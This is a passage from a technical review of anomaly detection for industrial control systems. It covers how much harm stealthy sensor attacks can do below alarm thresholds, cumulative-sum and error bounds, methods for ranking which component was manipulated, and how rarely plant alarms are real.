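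Predicting normal data more accurately did not reliably improve detection. A small addition to GDN reduced its prediction error on normal data by 27.3%. With the original mean and covariance, the detection rate at 1% false alarms rose from 67.1% to 72.1%. When Shi and colleagues recalculated the mean and covariance for the modified network, the detection rate fell to 50.4%.

The procedure is more useful for analysing a test than for running a plant, because the checks on separation and scoring need labelled attacks. The check on the model of normal doesn't need them, but a long attack can raise its result just as drift can. The limits for this check were set using GDN alone. They worked for the other four detectors on the same datasets, but in a trial on a batch chemical process, updating the model improved results on only 5 of the 17 recordings that the check had flagged.

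## How much harm can stay below the alarm threshold

An attack can change a detector's score and still go unnoticed, as long as the score stays below the alarm threshold. The case for relying on anomaly detectors rests on the assumption that such attacks cannot do serious harm. Researchers have tested this assumption by searching for harmful attacks that a detector misses and by calculating the most harm an unnoticed attack could do.

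### Why physics might protect the defender

To overflow a tank, an attacker has to let in more water than flows out, which changes the flow, level and pressure readings. To hide the attack, they have to falsify all these readings consistently for as long as it lasts. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* describes how to measure security on this basis, by finding the smallest number of channels an attacker must control to stay unnoticed. In its example of a small power network, the number ranges from two to six, depending on which generator the attacker targets.

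In 2019, Kravchik and Shabtai tested whether the physics of the process protected their own detectors from evasion. They assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector, including its trained weights, and can falsify readings from several sensors. Starting with 18 SWaT attacks that used false sensor readings, they ran a computer search for versions that would keep the physical effect without raising an alarm.

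In one of these attacks, a level sensor reports far more water than the tank holds, so the controller lets the tank run low. The search succeeded against a convolutional network that monitored only this sensor. After Kravchik and Shabtai added a second channel, the search could avoid an alarm only by dropping the false high reading, which removed the harm. The same happened with autoencoders. For some other attacks, the search failed even when the detector monitored only one channel.

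Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that operators can trust the detector's decisions, but their test doesn't support so broad a conclusion. As they acknowledge, other attacks might work even though these 18 did not, and they could not check how the plant would respond because they had only recorded data. The test also doesn't show how far the tank level could have fallen before an alarm.

The result depends heavily on what the attacker can access. In this test, the controller and the detector received the same readings, so each false reading had to mislead the controller without alerting the detector. An attacker who can send them different data avoids this constraint. Kravchik and Shabtai cite work by Erba and colleagues in which such an attacker evaded an autoencoder, though they consider it more realistic to assume that both receive the same readings. They also cite Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and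 Koutsoukos, who brought a reactor to a dangerous pressure using false sensor readings that both a linear model and a neural network classified as normal.

### The largest deviation that goes unnoticed

In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed a measure of how far an attacker could get undetected. The defender first chooses a quantity that matters for safety, such as the level in a tank. For each alarm threshold, the defender then calculates the average time between false alarms and the largest deviation per unit of time that an attacker could cause in that quantity without raising an alarm. Plotting one against the other gives a curve for each detector. At the same false-alarm rate, the better detector allows the smaller deviation.

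A detection rate doesn't measure how much harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm, because it is calculated from a fixed set of attacks. Lowering the threshold catches more of those attacks, but an adaptive attacker responds by making the attack small enough to stay undetected. The detection rate against such an attacker is therefore zero for every detector at every threshold, even though a lower threshold reduces the damage. Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of a benchmark's attacks, but one lets an attacker shift a tank's level by 2 cm an hour unnoticed and the other by 20 cm. The first gives operators ten times as long to find the problem another way.

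Urbina and colleagues found a similar contrast in the stage of SWaT that controls the water's acidity. A simple linear model, combined with a test that added up residuals over time, detected every attack they first tried. They then considered attackers who knew the detector, and compared a larger linear model with two nonlinear ones. None of the three could stop the attacker from eventually pushing the pH below 5, where the acid damages the plant's filtration membranes. This took more than five minutes with the best nonlinear model and less than three with the other two models.

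### Adding up small residuals

A per-sample threshold judges each residual separately, so residuals just below the limit can continue indefinitely. A cumulative sum also takes earlier residuals into account. It starts at S₀ = 0 and follows the rule

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − b),

where rₖ is the residual at step k. The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold T. The allowance b keeps ordinary noise from building up, so it has to be larger than the average size of a residual in normal operation.

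This rule limits the total residual an attacker can produce without an alarm. The maximum of 0 and a number is never less than the number itself, so

Sₖ ≥ Sₖ₋₁ + |rₖ| − b, and therefore |rₖ| ≤ Sₖ − Sₖ₋₁ + b.

Adding this up over N steps cancels all the intermediate sums and leaves

|r₁| + … + |r_N| ≤ S_N − S₀ + Nb ≤ T + Nb,

because S₀ is zero and S_N cannot exceed T without an alarm. The table compares this limit, for T = 10 and b = 0.5, with a per-sample limit of 3.

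| Steps | Largest total with the cumulative sum | Largest total with the per-sample limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 100 | 60 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 510 | 3,000 |

The cumulative sum is much stricter than the other test on long attacks but looser on very short ones, so there is reason to use both. Its limit also grows by b at every step, so it slows an attacker down but doesn't end the attack. Something else has to do that, such as an operator checking the tank by hand.

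The comparison is fair only if the two tests raise similar numbers of false alarms. Suppose normal residuals are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the detector takes one sample a second. Each test would then raise a false alarm less than once every three years on average. A per-sample threshold would have to be 0.6 to limit the total to 60 over 100 steps, and it would flag 23% of normal samples.

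A two-sided version can be stricter still. It keeps one sum for positive residuals and another for negative ones, so noise in opposite directions tends to cancel and b can be smaller. With b = 0.2 and the same T, the net residual over 100 steps is at most 30, and the detector raises about one false alarm a year.

These false-alarm figures assume that normal operation stays the same. If the standard deviation of the residuals rose from 0.5 to 0.75, their average size would be about 0.6, above the original allowance of 0.5. The one-sided sum would then climb by about 0.1 a step and raise a false alarm roughly every 100 seconds, while the per-sample limit of 3 would raise one about every four hours. A cumulative sum therefore needs a larger allowance on a plant whose normal behaviour drifts, which lets an attacker sustain larger residuals without raising an alarm.

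*Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems (2025)* describes a cumulative-sum test as designed for the quickest possible detection, but Urbina and colleagues found that most work before theirs used per-sample tests. They compared the two on a SWaT tank that could tolerate a 0.3 m error in its reported level without overflowing, using 20 unnoticed attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. The per-sample test prevented a spill only when its threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms, whereas the cumulative-sum test prevented one with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms.

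That is still more than eight false alarms a day from a single tank, and the estimate is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation. The cumulative sum's advantage is better established than the exact figure, because the advantage also appeared in records from a large US water utility and in a simulated power grid.

The utility's records also support the idea that modeling related channels together helps the defender. A model that used two closely correlated signals allowed a smaller undetected deviation than a model that used one, though Urbina and colleagues assumed that the attacker could falsify only one of the two signals.

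### Detecting slow departures

An attacker can also try to hide a slow change within the noise of a channel. *Truth Will Out* (Aoudi, Iturbe and Almgren, 2018) presents PASAD, a detector designed for this case. It checks whether a long run of recent readings still has the same structure as runs from normal operation, rather than predicting the next reading.

PASAD cuts a normal recording of one channel into overlapping windows and treats each window as a point in a space with one dimension per reading. It finds the few directions that account for most of the regular pattern in the recording and discards the rest as noise. The normal windows form a cluster in the directions it keeps. During operation, the score is the squared distance between the latest window and the centre of that cluster, so a small change in the shape or average of the signal can raise the score even if every reading stays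 in its usual range.

Aoudi and colleagues tested PASAD against three attacks on the Tennessee Eastman simulator that were meant to degrade production without attracting attention. PASAD detected all three, including two that caused no visible change in the plotted readings. When they compared it with a forecasting model combined with a cumulative sum, both methods detected an openly damaging attack, but only PASAD detected the one stealthy attack included. PASAD raised few false alarms in about 28 days of simulated normal operation, and few alarms of any kind in 106 days of data from a Swedish water distribution plant.

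These results are encouraging for slow changes, but the settings varied between tests. PASAD kept from 3 to 43 directions across the attacks on the simulator, and the threshold came from normal data recorded up to the start of each attack. Each result also comes from a single channel. A plant would have to monitor many channels with settings chosen in advance, which would probably produce more false alarms.

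The attacks were stealthy in that most readings stayed roughly within their normal range. Aoudi and colleagues did not adapt them to PASAD or calculate how much harm an attack could do while staying below its threshold. The experiments show that PASAD can catch some slow attacks that other detectors miss, but they don't establish a limit on the harm an adaptive attacker could do.

### From residuals to damage

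The same residuals can allow very different amounts of damage in different plants, so a limit on the residuals does not by itself limit the damage. In the simplest case, a detector predicts a tank's next level by adding the true net inflow to the last reported level. The error in the reported level is then the sum of all the residuals, so the cumulative-sum limit of 60 also limits that error. Whether an error of 60 causes an overflow depends on how much room is left in the tank.

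In most plants, the link between the detector's signal and the harm is less direct. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* gives an example with seven connected tanks, where the detector monitors the level in the first and the operator cares about the level in the sixth. Manipulating an actuator changes the sixth tank's level considerably while the detector's signal stays below its threshold. A tighter threshold on the first tank might help, but a sensor on the sixth would address the problem more directly.

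Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, derive a limit that takes the plant's behaviour into account. They consider an attacker who can replace every sensor reading but must keep the residual at or below a threshold ν. The quantity they limit is the estimation error, the gap between the plant's true state and the controller's estimate of it. For a stable linear plant,

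largest error ≤ G_d ε + G_a ν,

where ε is the size of the largest ordinary disturbance, and G_d and G_a describe how strongly the plant and the estimator can amplify disturbances and false readings. The limit holds for every unnoticed sensor attack, so the defender doesn't have to guess which one the attacker will choose.

In their example, ε is 0.5, G_d is 9.97 and G_a is 8.36. The threshold is 1.72, which guarantees no false alarms. The error can reach 9.97 × 0.5 + 8.36 × 1.72, or about 19.4, compared with 1.22 in normal operation. Even with a threshold of zero, the error could still reach about 5, because the false readings stop the real ones from correcting the estimate and ordinary disturbances build up unnoticed.

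An error this large can cause harm if a safety system relies on the estimate. Stafström and colleagues simulated a safety filter, a program that overrides commands that would take the plant into an unsafe state. An undetected attack still took the plant into an unsafe state when the filter allowed only for the normal error. Allowing for the larger error kept the plant safe, but such wide margins can make control less efficient.

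Lowering the threshold shrinks the limit but causes more false alarms. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated plants, Stafström and colleagues could often cut the threshold by a quarter without causing many more false alarms. In the example above, the same cut would lower the limit only from 19.4 to about 15.8. The simulated disturbances in their tests never exceeded a known size. Real disturbances have no guaranteed maximum, so the increase in false alarms on a real plant could be quite different.

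The controller can also rely less on its sensors, which reduces the attacker's influence but makes the estimate less accurate in normal operation. For an unstable plant, neither change puts a finite limit on the error, because even a small false reading can start one that keeps growing. Stafström and colleagues suggest stabilising such a plant with a local controller.

The type of controller also matters for attacks on actuators. In Urbina and colleagues' simulation of a power grid, a controller that responded only to the current error let an undetected attack hold the frequency away from its 60 Hz target. A controller that also responded to the accumulated error eventually brought the frequency back, although the temporary deviation could still be large. Since a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators, a defender would need to limit the peak deviation as well as the final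 one. For attacks on sensors, the type of controller made no difference to the long-term effect.

### What adaptive attackers can still do

Harmful attacks can stay below the alarm threshold. Urbina and colleagues note that an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can move the plant to any unsafe state while keeping the residuals at zero apart from noise. Adjusting the threshold or using a cumulative sum of the residuals would not expose such an attack.

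An attacker with less access is more limited. Someone who controls only the actuators cannot predict exactly how the plant will respond, because demand and other disturbances also affect the readings. Urbina and colleagues gave their simulated attacker perfect knowledge of future electricity demand, and expect a real one to act more cautiously to avoid an alarm. When an attacker controls only some of the sensors, the protection depends on both the detector's design and which sensors the attacker can reach.

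The evidence is weakest for the neural detectors that much of this research proposes. The limit T + Nb still holds when a cumulative sum is applied to a neural network's residuals, but turning it into a limit on damage requires a model of the plant, which many users of these detectors hoped to avoid building. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* reports a lack of methods for measuring the harm unnoticed attacks can do in nonlinear plants. Even for linear plants, the calculations become slow as the plant gets larger.

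A plant can start with one safety-critical quantity. Engineers can estimate how quickly an attacker could shift it unnoticed at the false-alarm rate the plant accepts, then compare that speed with the safety margin and the time between independent checks. If a tank has 30 cm to spare and the unnoticed error can grow by 2 cm an hour, a manual reading every eight hours would reveal the error before it exceeded 16 cm. At 20 cm an hour, the tank could overflow after an hour and a half.

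## Finding which component was manipulated

When an attack triggers a system-wide alarm, operators still have to work out which of the plant's dozens of sensors and actuators to check first. Several methods rank these components by how much each contributed to the alarm. Some recent papers report very accurate rankings, but a broad test in 2024 had much less encouraging results.

### Detection, attribution and diagnosis

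*From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on SWaT's feed tank in which the attacker fixes the level reading at a low value. The controller leaves the inlet pump running and the outlet valve closed, and the tank overflows while the operators' screens look normal.

Detection shows only that the plant is behaving abnormally. Attribution ranks the channels. If an attacker holds a level sensor's reading at a fixed value, a good ranking would put that sensor above the pump and the valve, which are both following the controller's commands. Diagnosis determines that the level reading is false and whether an attacker or a worn-out sensor is responsible. Even a perfect ranking can't identify which of the two is responsible, because a sensor that got stuck at the same value by itself would produce the same data.

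### How a disturbance spreads

The simplest way to trace an alarm to a component is to rank the channels by the size of their residuals. Kravchik and Shabtai tried this on ten SWaT attacks, and the manipulated component was among the top few channels in eight. The method doesn't work well in general because a manipulation can also disturb other channels.

Controllers in a plant respond to false readings. A false level reading changes what the pump does, which changes the flow and then the level in the next tank. Any of these channels can end up further from its expected value than the false reading, which may look normal. For example, a reading that an attacker holds constant can be easy for a forecasting network to predict.

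Fung and colleagues describe an attack on SWaT that raised the reading of a chemical sensor, AIT504, which shut down the plant's reverse-osmosis process. The sensor's own residual in a recurrent network was too small to trigger an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when the plant's response had pushed many other channels away from their expected values.

### Three ways to rank the channels

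Suppose a detector monitors a tank's level, its inflow and the pressure at the bottom, each measured in standard deviations from its normal average. An attacker holds the level reading at −2. The controller responds by raising the inflow to 1, the tank fills, and the pressure rises to 1. The detector has learned three rules from normal operation:

next level = level

next inflow = −0.5 × level

next pressure = 0.5 × level + 0.5 × pressure

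If all three readings then stay the same for one more step, the methods produce the following scores:

| | Level (false) | Inflow | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed value | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted value | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Squared residual | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Gradient times input | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Drop in the squared pressure residual when this input is set to 0 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.75 |

Ranking by residual puts the pressure sensor first, although it is working correctly. The false level reading has no residual because it is constant, and the inflow has none because the controller is responding as it normally does to a low level.

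A saliency map scores each input by multiplying its value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the detector's mean squared residual changes with that input. The level has a value of −2 and a gradient of −0.5, so its score is 1.0, the highest of the three.

Perturbation methods change an input and measure the effect on the output. Setting the level to its normal average of 0 moves the predicted pressure from −0.5 to 0.5, which cuts the squared residual from 2.25 to 0.25. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, which come from other areas of machine learning, make many such changes and fit a simpler model to the results. Fung and colleagues applied them to the channel with the largest residual, as in the last row of the table.

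The gradient and perturbation methods are right here only because the level is the false reading. If the level really were low and the attacker had falsified the pressure instead, every number in the table would be the same, but ranking by residual would be right and the other two methods wrong. Operators can tell from the data only that the level and the pressure contradict each other. To find out which is false, they need more evidence, such as a longer record of the flows or a look inside the tank.

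### The 2024 comparison

Fung and colleagues tested attribution on 156 manipulations: 43 from SWaT, 24 from WADI and 89 from their own runs of the Tennessee Eastman simulator. If an attack changed several channels, they counted each change as a separate manipulation. The five detectors were a convolutional network, two recurrent networks (a GRU and an LSTM), PASAD, and an autoregressive model, which predicts each channel from its own last ten values.

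One study compared ranking channels by residual with eight attribution methods. Four of these were gradient-based, consisting of saliency maps and three variants. The other four were LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and direct replacement of a channel's values.

Fung and colleagues used a synthetic benchmark to choose the best of the eight methods. They took an input and treated the network's prediction for it as the correct answer, so that every residual was zero. They then shifted one channel by two standard deviations and checked where each method ranked it. With the convolutional network on SWaT, the shifted channel's average position was 2.6 for saliency maps and SHAP, 3.8 for LEMNA and 16.4 for residuals. They then tested only saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA on the 156 manipulations.

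#### Results at the first alarm

The table shows how ranking by residual performed at the moment of the first alarm.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| Recurrent network (GRU) | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |
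| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| Autoregressive model | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |

The average rank is the manipulated channel's position divided by the number of channels, averaged over all detected manipulations. For example, if the manipulated channel comes tenth of the 51 in SWaT, its rank is 10/51, or 0.196. Lower values are better, and a random order would average about 0.5.

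The best result, 39%, covers only the manipulations that the convolutional network detected. Across all 156 manipulations, the manipulated channel ranked first in 40, or 26%. The scoring is somewhat harsh, because two channels manipulated in the same attack cannot both rank first. The 156 manipulations belong to 136 separate attacks and simulated anomalies, so a perfect method would score 87%.

PASAD and the autoregressive model detected the most manipulations, using a looser threshold than the neural networks, but were the worst at locating them. Fung and colleagues think they locate manipulations poorly because both model each channel separately. A pump that responds correctly to a false level reading can then look as abnormal as the reading.

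The more elaborate methods did worse than residuals at the first alarm, although they had done much better on the benchmark, which involved finding a single clean change in otherwise perfect data. With the three networks, their average ranks were 0.193 to 0.257, compared with 0.141 to 0.187 for residuals (lower is better). Benchmark results were evidently a poor guide to performance on attacks.

#### The effect of timing

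About half of the networks' alarms came within the first 50 samples of an attack, when the 50-sample input still included data from before the attack. Attribution was usually worst for these early alarms. With the convolutional network, LEMNA's average rank was 0.388 for alarms in the first 50 samples, 0.122 for those in the next 50 and 0.096 for later ones.

Saliency maps and SHAP identified the manipulated component best when the alarm came between 50 and 99 samples after the manipulation began, though only 9 to 12 manipulations per network fell in that range. Fung and colleagues suggest that by then the input contains enough of the manipulation but not too many of its side effects. The results for residuals fit this explanation less well, since with two of the three networks residuals did best on the latest alarms. Some early alarms may also have been unrelated to the manipulation, because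 any threshold crossing during an attack counted as a detection.

In a second test, Fung and colleagues gave every method 50 samples starting exactly when the attack began. LEMNA's average rank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 with the convolutional network, from 0.242 to 0.083 with the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 with the LSTM, making it the best method for all three. Saliency maps and SHAP also improved, while residuals improved with only one network.

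Operators don't know when an attack started, so they could not get these results at the time of the alarm. Fung and colleagues suggest using attribution on historian data afterwards, when an engineer can try several possible start times.

LEMNA also worked on manipulations that the detector had missed, provided the start time was known. With the convolutional network, its average rank was 0.106 for missed manipulations and 0.112 for detected ones. For residuals, the average rank was about twice as high for missed manipulations (0.334) as for detected ones (0.164). This fits Shi and colleagues' point that a single score can discard evidence of an attack that is present in the data. Without an alarm, however, someone would need another reason to look for that evidence.

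#### Valves, pumps and small manipulations

Even with a known start time, on-off actuators were hard to identify. The table gives average ranks for the convolutional network.

| Manipulated channel | Residuals | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.162 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.085 |
| Actuator with a continuous range | 0.306 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| On-off actuator | 0.330 | 0.281 | 0.275 | 0.291 |

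Fung and colleagues think this is probably because the methods treat an on-off state as an ordinary number. A small change in position is meaningful for a continuous valve, but not for one that can only be open or closed.

The type of actuator may not explain the whole gap. The simulator supplied 33 of the 60 actuator manipulations, and its actuators are continuous, while SWaT's pumps and valves are on-off, so the comparison is partly between a simulator and a real plant. The same problem affects the comparison of LEMNA's average rank for attacks on one channel (0.070) and on several (0.252), because every simulated anomaly changed only one channel.

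The manipulations ranged from 0.06 to 91 standard deviations, and all the methods did worse on smaller ones. For the three networks, the correlation between the logarithm of manipulation size and the average rank was between −0.34 and about −0.6. The methods therefore work best on very large manipulations, which operators can often spot without help.

Fung and colleagues also tried less abrupt manipulations in the simulator. On five sensors for which all three networks detected every version, the less abrupt versions took at least three times as long to detect on average, and every method ranked the manipulated channel lower. Five cases are too few to measure the size of the effect, but its direction favors the attacker.

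#### Combining methods

Because the methods fail on different manipulations, Fung and colleagues combined residuals, saliency maps and LEMNA. They put the three scores on a common scale and added them up. For actuators, where residuals do badly, they multiplied the other two scores by a weight β:

score = residual + β × (saliency map + LEMNA).

The combined score outperformed each of its parts at most time steps, including when the start of the attack was unknown. With the convolutional network, the best β was between 1.5 and 3.25 in all six combinations of dataset and timing tested. The score did best with β = 2.5 and data from 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, so waiting briefly before ranking the channels may help.

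β was chosen using the same attacks on which the improvement was measured, so the improvement is probably somewhat larger than it would be on new attacks. However, the best weight was above 1 every time, which supports relying less on residuals for actuators.

### Conditional attribution

Replacing a channel's readings with its average can create a combination of values that the plant never produces. The detector's score may then change because the combination is unusual, whether or not that channel caused the alarm. Mishra, Patil and colleagues try to avoid this by substituting readings from similar periods of normal operation (*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, 2026).

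For each channel j, their method finds the K normal periods in which the other channels looked most like they do now. It puts channel j's readings from each of those periods into the current data W, and averages the drop in the anomaly score f:

φⱼ = (1/K) Σₖ [f(W) − f(W with channel j taken from normal period k)].

The method uses K = 3 and periods of 50 readings, and compares them in compressed form to reduce the influence of noise. In the tank example, replacing the false level with its overall average of 0 leaves a pressure residual of 0.5. If the level was about 1 in normal periods with similar pressure and inflow, using that value instead would remove the residual.

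This should work best when the other channels are still trustworthy. If a disturbance has spread or the attacker has falsified several channels, there may be no normal period that resembles the current one.

On SWaT, the better of two versions placed 53.7% of the manipulated channels in the top three, averaged over attacks. ShaTS, the best existing method in the comparison, placed 39.3%. SHAP placed 5.5%, no better than the 5.9% expected from a random ranking of 51 channels.

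Results varied widely between attacks. The better version ranked every manipulated channel in the top three for 17 of the 36 attacks, only some of them for five, and none for the remaining 14. At least five of those 14 involved a pump or valve, which fits the weakness Fung and colleagues found, but the method also located pumps or valves in several other attacks.

Results differed even between two attacks on the same sensor, AIT504. In one, the method ranked the sensor in the top three and gave it 92.5% of the total attribution. In the other, it ranked the sensor between sixth and tenth and gave it 1%.

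Mishra and colleagues also scored how early and how persistently a manipulated channel appeared in the top three during an attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attack 36 scored 0.716, although it was one of the 14 attacks with no manipulated channel in the top three in the main results. Whether the ranking helped an operator could therefore have depended on when they looked at it.

They also tried the method on a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. Process engineers judged that it identified the right group of sensors for nearly all the anomalies they reviewed. The anomalies were process problems and synthetic disturbances rather than attacks, and the paper gives no accuracy figure for them.

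### Causal and structural methods

A causal model deals with the spread of a disturbance more directly. Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Digital Twins for Cyber-Physical Security in Water Systems*, learn a graph of which channels influence which, then predict each channel from those that influence it. If a falsely low level reading keeps a pump running, the pump's behaviour still fits the reading. Only the reading should look suspicious, because it doesn't fit the flows that determine the level.

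The paper reports that the method ranked the true cause first 78.4% of the time on known attacks from SWaT, WADI and HAI, and in the top three 91.3% of the time. Accuracy on SWaT was 89.4% for single-point attacks but 68.1% for stealthy attacks. The paper doesn't state which part of an attack was analysed or how attacks on several channels were scored.

In their main example, they describe SWaT's attack 1 as a manipulation of the level sensor LIT101, and count it as a success that their method ranks LIT101 first and treats the valve MV101 as a downstream effect. But Mishra and colleagues list MV101 as the manipulated channel. If Mishra and colleagues are right, the causal method ranked an effect above its cause. One wrong label would hardly change the overall accuracy, but it would raise doubts about the other labels.

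Evangelatos and colleagues avoid learning the direction of cause and effect. They connect related channels in a graph and define an energy that is low when the plant's state looks normal:

E(x) = Σ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ φᵢ(xᵢ),

where the first sum covers connected pairs of channels and the second covers individual channels. One of their scores for a sensor is the size of the gradient, |∂E/∂xᵢ|. For an on-off actuator, they use the difference in energy between its two states, which makes more sense than treating the state as a continuous number.

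A broken relation between two channels doesn't by itself identify which one was manipulated. If the energy for a pair is (xᵢ − xⱼ)², for example, the gradient is equally large for both channels. A false sensor stands out only if it contradicts several others. Evangelatos and colleagues acknowledge that their graph doesn't show what caused what, and they use knowledge of the control logic and the order of events to work that out.

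They report that the top-ranked channel was almost always correct on SWaT once the model included enough channels. However, they compared the method only with GNNExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks, which was almost never right. They don't state how many attacks they used or when in each attack they applied the method. As they added channels, the top-ranked channel was correct more often, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which reflects the whole ranking, fell. The rest of the ranking may therefore be unreliable even when the top channel is correct.

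### Explanations from language models

An operator given only a ranking of channels has to work out why each one is on it. *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-5-mini, to write that explanation. The detector summarises each sensor's last 30 readings with statistics such as the mean and the slope, and compares these with what is normal for the current actuator settings. GPT-5-mini then describes which relation between a sensor and an actuator looks wrong. It normally can't change the detector's decision, but it makes the decision when the detector finds no clear match.

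The experiments measure only detection, with an F1 score of 0.89 on SWaT. The only evidence for diagnosis is one example, in which an attacker forced the valve MV101 open and the tank's level rose. The language model named MV101 and the pump P101 as the main suspected components. The attack appears to be the one that Homaei and colleagues attribute to the level sensor LIT101.

That is a reasonable place to start looking, but the example considered only three actuators, so picking two at random would include the right one two-thirds of the time. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and a newer one might well do better. Testing that would require comparing the explanations with the known causes of many attacks.

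### Why the accuracy figures are not comparable

The studies differ in what they measured and when.

| Study | Result | When the method was applied | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fung and colleagues | Manipulated channel first in at most 39% of detected cases | At the first alarm; separately, from the known start | 67 public manipulations, 89 simulated |
| Mishra and colleagues | 53.7% of manipulated channels in the top three | During anomalies; no separate result for the first alarm | 36 public attacks |
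| Homaei and colleagues | True cause first in 78.4% of cases | Not stated | Public attacks from three testbeds |
| Evangelatos and colleagues | Top-ranked channel almost always correct | Not stated | Public SWaT attacks, number not stated |
| Woo and colleagues | One correct pair of suspects | About 250 seconds into the attack | One public attack |

The tests behind the 39% figure from 2024 and the 78.4% figure from 2025 may not have been equally hard, so the increase may not reflect progress. Fung and colleagues' results depend heavily on the timing of the data, and Homaei and colleagues don't report the timing of theirs. Fung and colleagues also counted each manipulated channel separately, which lowers the highest possible score.

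The results for older methods suggest the tests differed. Homaei and colleagues report that SHAP put the true cause in the top three 68.7% of the time, while Mishra and colleagues report 5.5% for a version of SHAP. The two studies used different detectors, datasets and scoring rules, so each figure could be right for its own test. But if the test can change one method's result this much, a gap between two new methods in separate papers is weak evidence about which is better.

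The 2025 and 2026 benchmark results all come from attacks on SWaT, WADI and HAI that have been public for years, so researchers could see how a method performed on them while still developing it. None of the studies tested against an attacker who was trying to make the ranking point to the wrong component.

A fairer comparison would apply the newer methods to the same manipulations at the first alarm and count missed attacks as well as detected ones. Much of what this requires is already available, because Fung and colleagues have released their attribution code, their modified simulator and a set of 286 simulated manipulations.

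## What an alarm without diagnosis is worth

Operators can act on an alarm only if they know how to respond. Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* recommends that a process plant define four things for every alarm: what triggers it, what response it requires, how soon the operator must respond and what happens if nobody does. A high-pressure alarm on a vessel can meet this standard, but a system-wide alarm usually can't, because a stuck valve, an unusually cold week and an intruder can all make a plant look abnormal, and each calls for a different response.

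The case against relying on these alarms for security is that nearly all of them are false. When one is real, operators still have to find the affected component and decide whether the cause is a fault or an attack. The search takes time, and acting on a wrong guess can itself do damage.

### How many alarms are real

Blakely's false-alarm budget of 0.1% allows about three false alarms a day, or 1,051 a year. If the detector also catches one real attack a year and raises one alarm for it, about one alarm in a thousand is real. More generally,

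share of alarms that are real = ad / (ad + f),

where a is the number of attacks a year, d is the chance of catching each one and f is the number of false alarms a year. Since f is so much larger than ad, a better detection rate helps less than one might expect. Going from catching half of all attacks to catching every one only improves the share from 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 1,050.

A typical plant probably faces fewer than one attack a year. *Frontline responders* (Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2025) notes that publicly confirmed attacks on industrial systems remain relatively rare. With one attack every ten years, about one alarm in 10,500 would be real. The calculation also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 0.1% in service, and the results on SWaT showed that it may not.

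The figure depends heavily on what counts as one alarm. If the attack lasts an hour and the detector flags every sample, with one taken every 30 seconds, that could count as 120 alarms or as one.

| What counts as an alarm | False alarms a year | Real alarms a year | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged sample | 1,051 | 120 | 1 in 10 |
| Each run of flagged samples, if false ones come in tens | 105 | 1 | 1 in 106 |
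| Each run of two or more, if a false one is followed by another half the time | 263 | 1 | 1 in 264 |
| Each run of two or more, if false ones are independent | 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |

The first row makes the detector look better than it is, because all 120 real alarms come from the same attack. The last row is too optimistic because readings from a real plant are correlated, so false alarms often come in runs. Waiting for a second flagged sample also means missing some attacks. If a detector randomly flags only 1% of an attack's samples, it has about a 1% chance of flagging two in a row within an hour.

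Plants can also group alarms by cause. According to Processing Magazine, some facilities with hundreds of thousands of conventional alarms a month have found that a handful of repeating alarms made up most of the total. If engineers could trace 80% of the 1,051 false alarms to a few causes and fix them, 210 would remain, and about one alarm in 211 would be real. But engineers can't easily tell that two alarms share a cause if neither shows which component is involved, so better diagnosis would also help reduce false alarms.

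Some alarms that are not caused by attacks are still useful. If the detector also catches 20 equipment faults a year, about one alarm in 51 is caused by a real problem. Only one in 21 of those problems is an attack, though, so operators would learn from experience to respond to real alarms by calling maintenance.

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, found that analysts who monitor office networks make a related distinction. The analysts separated false alarms, which have no real security event behind them, from "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects something the organisation has decided to accept. They attributed most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers. An equivalent in a plant might be an alarm during a planned pump replacement. The detector correctly registers a change, and a maintenance calendar would explain the alarm better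 than a more accurate model would.

### Choosing a response

Suppose a system-wide alarm sounds while the tank's level reading is low and the inflow is high. At least three causes fit.

| Cause | True level | What to do with the inflow | Who fixes the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level sensor is stuck at a low value | High | Stop it | Maintenance replaces the sensor |
| An intruder is falsifying the level reading | High | Stop it by hand | The security team isolates the compromised controller |
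| The tank is leaking | Low | Keep it running for now | Maintenance repairs the tank |

If the operators assume a leak and the reading is false, the tank overflows. If they assume a false reading and the tank is leaking, they stop the inflow and the outlet pump may run dry. Replacing the sensor solves the problem only in the first case, because in the second the intruder can falsify the new sensor's readings too.

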